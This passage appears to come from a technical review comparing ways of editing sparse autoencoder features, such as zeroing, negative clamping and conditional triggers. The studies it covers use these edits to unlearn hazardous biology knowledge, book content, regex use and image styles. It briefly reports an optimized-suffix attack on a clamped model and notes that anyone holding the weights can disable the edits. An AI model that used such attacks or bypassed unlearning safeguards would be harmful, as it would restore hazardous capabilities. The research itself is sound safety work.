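| Clamp to −12 | −12 (−12) | −12 (−18) |
| Clamp to −12 only where the feature fires | 0 (0) | −12 (−18) |

Scaling a feature by zero and clamping it to zero are the same edit. Both remove the feature's contribution where it is active and change nothing where it is inactive. Subtracting 6 has the same effect on a token where the feature's activation is 6, but it also pushes inactive tokens to −6, a value the encoder never outputs. If a feature fires on 0.12 percent of tokens, subtracting a constant changes 99,880 inactive tokens for every 120 active ones.

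Clamping to −12 also changes every token, unless the user applies it only where the feature fires. This conditional clamp gives the same result as scaling by −2 where the feature's value is 6, but where the value is 1, scaling gives −2 and the clamp still gives −12. Low values are the most likely to be false positives, so the conditional clamp makes large changes at some tokens where the concept is absent.

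Setting the projection onto a dense direction to zero changes almost every activation, and zero may not be the projection's value when the concept is absent.

### Zero and negative values in a biology test

Most of the evidence on reducing SAE features comes from unlearning, which aims to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep the rest. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They scored only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, which makes lucky guesses unlikely.

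The first test used Gemma 2B, a feature that fires on text about natural selection and adaptation, and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the correct answer, A, with a probability above 0.99. Values down to −5 changed little. Between −10 and −15, probability began to shift from A to a wrong answer, C. By about −20, the model chose C with a probability above 0.99, so it was confident in the wrong answer rather than guessing. The edit worked for 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices, and accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions did not fall at values down to −30.

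Farrell and colleagues conclude that zeroing is ineffective and that negative values are necessary. Their experiment covers one feature and one question, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. The edits also differed a lot in size. The feature's highest value on WMDP-Bio text was 10.88, so zeroing subtracts at most that much, whereas clamping to −20 subtracts between 20 and 31 wherever the feature fires.

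They clamped only on tokens where the feature was active. They also tried multiplying the feature by a negative number, which removed about as much knowledge but had more side effects, especially when they edited several features at once. This is a little surprising, since a multiplier makes smaller changes where the feature fires weakly by mistake. One possible reason is that a multiplier large enough to have an effect on weak activations overshoots on strong ones. With a factor of −20, a value of 1 becomes −20, but 10 becomes −200.

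In a larger test on Gemma 2 2B, they clamped 10, 20 or 50 features and compared the results with RMU, a method that fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on other text. Clamping could remove about as much knowledge as RMU. It lowered MMLU scores more, though it seemed to raise the loss on ordinary web text less.

A model's score on this benchmark can fall without the model losing knowledge. Gemma 2B got 172 questions right in every ordering of the options. It still got 39 of them right in every ordering when the prompt showed only the options.

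### Deciding when to clamp

Two studies from 2025 kept the negative clamp but changed the condition that triggers it. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) raised the trigger threshold slightly above zero. Their reason is that SAE features are rarely exactly zero, which is hard to reconcile with Gemma Scope SAEs, where most features are zero on most tokens. A higher threshold can still help, because the weakest false positives no longer trigger the clamp.

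They also tried clamping a refusal feature to −500 whenever a biology feature fired above the trigger. The table shows accuracy for Gemma 2 2B on all of WMDP-Bio and on part of MMLU, where guessing would give 25 percent.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp five biology features to −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Clamp the refusal feature to −500 | 27.2% | 53.5% |

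Both clamps removed more of the targeted knowledge than RMU did, but they also lowered MMLU scores more. Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, on which the refusal clamp gets 0.82 and RMU gets 0.81. A user who cares more about general ability would prefer RMU.

The refusal clamp probably works by disrupting the model. Clamping the refusal feature to a strongly negative value pushes the model away from refusal, and the feature isn't specific to biology, yet this edit lowered the biology score the most. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the clamped model with optimized suffixes, it kept producing gibberish. The biology features seem to have triggered the clamp, which changed the model's activations so much that it couldn't answer.

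Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, decide once for the whole input whether to clamp the features. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, measures the share of tokens on which at least one of the selected features fires. If the share exceeds a threshold, it clamps all the selected features to a large negative value on every token, and otherwise it changes nothing.

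Suppose the threshold is 10 percent and an input has 50 tokens. If a biology feature fires on one token of a cooking question, that is 2 percent of the tokens, so the model runs normally. A clamp that acts token by token would have edited that one token. If features fire on 15 tokens of a virology question, that is 30 percent, so the method clamps them on all 50 tokens, including the 35 where they do not fire.

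The next table gives results for Gemma 2 2B. WMDP-Bio and MMLU again include only questions that the original model got right in every ordering, so that model scores 100 on both. MT-Bench rates the model's answers out of 10. Each row shows the setting that removed the most knowledge while keeping at least 99 percent on MMLU.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100 | 100 | 7.36 |
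| Clamp only on tokens where a feature fires | 59.2 | 99.0 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 | 7.21 |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6 | 99.3 | 7.78 |

The MMLU scores in the last three rows differ by at most about one question out of 305, so the methods differ mainly in how much knowledge they removed. Part of the gain over the token-by-token clamp comes from how Muhamed and colleagues chose features. They used average squared activation, which alone lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 8 percent on average. The new trigger explains the lack of side effects, since it kept MMLU above 99 percent at similar or better levels of forgetting, whereas clamping below −100 without it lowered MMLU accuracy.

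Muhamed and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the shares measured on Wikipedia text, so about one harmless Wikipedia passage in 20 triggers the clamp. Raising the percentile reduces these false alarms but lets more of the hazardous questions through.

A harder test is to make a model forget the Harry Potter books but not a fan wiki about them. The guardrail lowered the model's score on questions about the books from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on the wiki rose from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU barely changed the score on the books. The guardrail was less effective at stopping the model from reciting passages, lowering that score only from 15.8 to 8.7.

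None of these edits deletes anything from the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can switch them off. The edits therefore suit a model that people can use only through a company's servers.

### Regular expressions, and why the side effects were small

The company Benchify used a language model to write software tests and wanted it to avoid regular expressions, which are compact patterns for matching text, because tests that used them raised more false alarms. In Tilde Research's *Sieve* (2024), Adam Karvonen and three co-authors used SAE features to detect when the model was about to use regular expressions and to steer it away from them.

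In *sieve coding*, Tilde Research tested constant edits, which apply to every token, and conditional edits, which depend on the feature's activation. The baselines were linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, and steering vectors built from contrasting examples. Tilde Research reports that the SAE methods gave the best available trade-offs between removing regular expressions and preserving the model's other abilities. The experiments used a Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the team trained its own SAEs for the Llama model on a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions.

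Benchify had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers, but neither solved the problem. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, wrote on the Alignment Forum that he was surprised SAE steering allowed finer control than prompting, since a prompt can state exactly what the user wants. He thought Benchify's instructions were so long that the model couldn't follow them all, and that fixing one failure by rewording the prompt caused another. He guessed that larger models would not have this difficulty.

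A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that the side effects are small because the edit is conditional and does nothing if the feature doesn't fire, whereas a prompt is present on every input. The commenter added that this depends a lot on how well the encoder works as a classifier. According to a reply to another comment, clamping to zero is even more conditional, because the amount it removes also depends on the activation. By the same reasoning, removing a dense direction should do little harm where the direction was absent, while adding a constant probably always has side effects.

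The guardrail experiment supports the first commenter, because the same kind of clamp did much less damage with a trigger than without one. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, amplified refusal features on all inputs, and benchmark scores fell even on safe ones. But selectivity can't be the whole explanation for the regular expressions. By Marks's account, the probe baselines were also used for both detection and steering. If those edits were conditional too, the SAE's advantage over them must come from better detection or a better direction. Marks put the chance at about 30 percent that the team had just been unlucky with its data for the probes.

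The rarer the concept, the more accurate the detector has to be. Suppose regular expressions make up one token in 1,000, and a feature fires on 90 percent of those tokens and on 0.1 percent of all others. In a million tokens, it fires correctly 900 times and wrongly 999 times. More than half of the edits therefore change unrelated code, but they still leave 99.9 percent of the unrelated tokens unchanged.

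To test the role of the detector, Farrell and colleagues kept the encoder's biology features as the trigger but pushed along the decoder directions of randomly chosen features. In Gemma 2 2B, the random directions removed much less knowledge and raised the loss more than the real ones, so the direction mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked as well as the real ones, so pushing only when the biology features fired was apparently enough.

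Commenters also asked about a baseline that checks the finished code for regular expressions and generates it again if it finds any, which needs no access to the model's activations. One of the study's authors replied that the team had not considered this and expected it to do well. The number of attempts grows with the number of rules. If the model breaks one rule 10 percent of the time, it needs 1.1 attempts on average, but with 20 such rules it needs 8.2.

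### Removing styles and objects from images

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from noise and turn it into a picture over many steps. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, edit SAE features at every step to keep an unwanted style or object out of the picture. Their rule is multiplicative. For a selected feature with value $v$, it gives

$$v' = \gamma\,m_c\,v \ \text{ if } v > m, \qquad v' = v \ \text{ otherwise}$$

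Here $m_c$ is the feature's average on images with the concept, $m$ is its average over the whole validation set, and $\gamma$ is negative. The edit applies only when the feature exceeds $m$, so weak activations do not trigger it. With $\gamma = -1$, $m_c = 2$ and $m = 0.5$, values of 0 and 0.4 stay the same, while a value of 3 becomes −6. Cywiński and Deja describe the factor as normalized by $m_c$, but the printed formula multiplies by $m_c$ instead of dividing, so rescaling the SAE's values would change the strength of the edit.

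They tested the method on a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, in which a classifier checks the generated images.

| Measure | Removing a style | Removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier no longer recognizes the removed concept | 96.8% | 84.2% |
| Recognizes other concepts of the same type | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| Recognizes concepts of the other type | 98.1% | 76.8% |
| Average | 97.9% | 83.7% |
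| Best competing method, average | 91.2% | 94.3% |

The method was the best of ten for styles and came second for objects, well behind a method that fine-tunes the model. It slows image generation by about 10 percent. All these results use negative factors, so they show that flipping the sign works, but they don't rule out that zeroing would work too.

### Two reasons why zeroing may fall short

When zeroing one feature leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, other features may carry the same concept, or the SAE may have missed part of it. Suppose later layers respond to the activation's projection on the direction $d_j$ of the edited feature. Leaving out the decoder's constant, which is the same on every token, that projection is

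$$x \cdot d_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j) + e \cdot d_j$$

If the feature contributes 6, related features contribute 8 and the reconstruction error contributes 4, the total is 18. Zeroing the feature leaves 12. Clamping it to −12 brings the total to zero, because the negative contribution along $d_j$ cancels what the other two sources add. Negative values would therefore help under either explanation, so we can't tell from their success in the biology test which one is right.

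We would learn more by zeroing all the related features together. In the example, this leaves only the 4 units from the error. If the concept remains, the SAE has missed something important. If it disappears, the other features were responsible and no negative values are needed.

Some evidence suggests that other features also carry the concept. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which Marks co-wrote, removed a group of gender features from a classifier that had wrongly learned to rely on gender. According to *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, setting those features to their average activation was enough to correct the classifier, without negative values. For image generators, *SAEmnesia* (2025) says a main difficulty is that concepts are spread over entangled representations, and it trains its SAE with supervision so that it can target specific concepts. *Disentangled Sparse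 Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) accepts that a concept uses many features and trains the SAE to keep the activation patterns of different concepts apart.

Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, also edited many features without going below zero. They fine-tuned small models on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, then tried to remove one author at a time. They selected the 50 to 500 features most active on that author relative to the others and multiplied each by a factor between 1 and 0.018, with the smallest factor for the feature most specific to that author. The table shows the rise in loss on the author to be removed divided by the rise on the authors to be kept.

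| Features in the SAE | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

All the ratios are above 1, so scaling down many features hurt the target more than the rest. Larger SAEs helped in the larger models, where they also reduced the overlap between features active on the two groups of authors.

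Both losses in these ratios include damage from the SAE itself, because Hatua and colleagues pass the edited reconstruction to the next layer and drop the reconstruction error. Suppose the edit alone raises the losses by 6 and 1. If the SAE adds 2 to each, the ratio is 8 to 3, or 2.7. With a better SAE that adds only 0.5, the ratio is 6.5 to 1.5, or 4.3, although the edit is no more selective. Larger SAEs usually reconstruct better, which could explain part of the trend.

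The other explanation, that the SAE misses part of the concept, is most plausible for narrow targets such as one person. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, point out that SAEs are trained to explain variance, and a single person accounts for very little of it. In a Qwen model, the three strongest directions in background text had about 329 times as much energy (summed squared size) as the three strongest that remained in the target text after those were removed. Modelling the background therefore explains far more variance, and the SAE may blend the person into broader features. Zeroing those features would then harm other knowledge too. The image experiments fit this account, since Cywiński and Deja's method was less accurate on concepts absent from its SAE's training data.

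To help the SAE isolate the target, Zehavi and colleagues reword each text about the person in several ways, then train part of the SAE to respond alike to all the versions and differently to other text. Their edit subtracts $\alpha$ times each selected feature's contribution, which scales the feature by $1 - \alpha$. This sets the feature to zero at $\alpha = 1$ and below zero at higher strengths, and it doesn't affect tokens where the feature doesn't fire. On TOFU, with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, this did substantially better than edits with a standard SAE and was competitive with RMU. The gain came from how they trained and selected features, so for narrow targets the SAE itself seems to be a large part of the problem.
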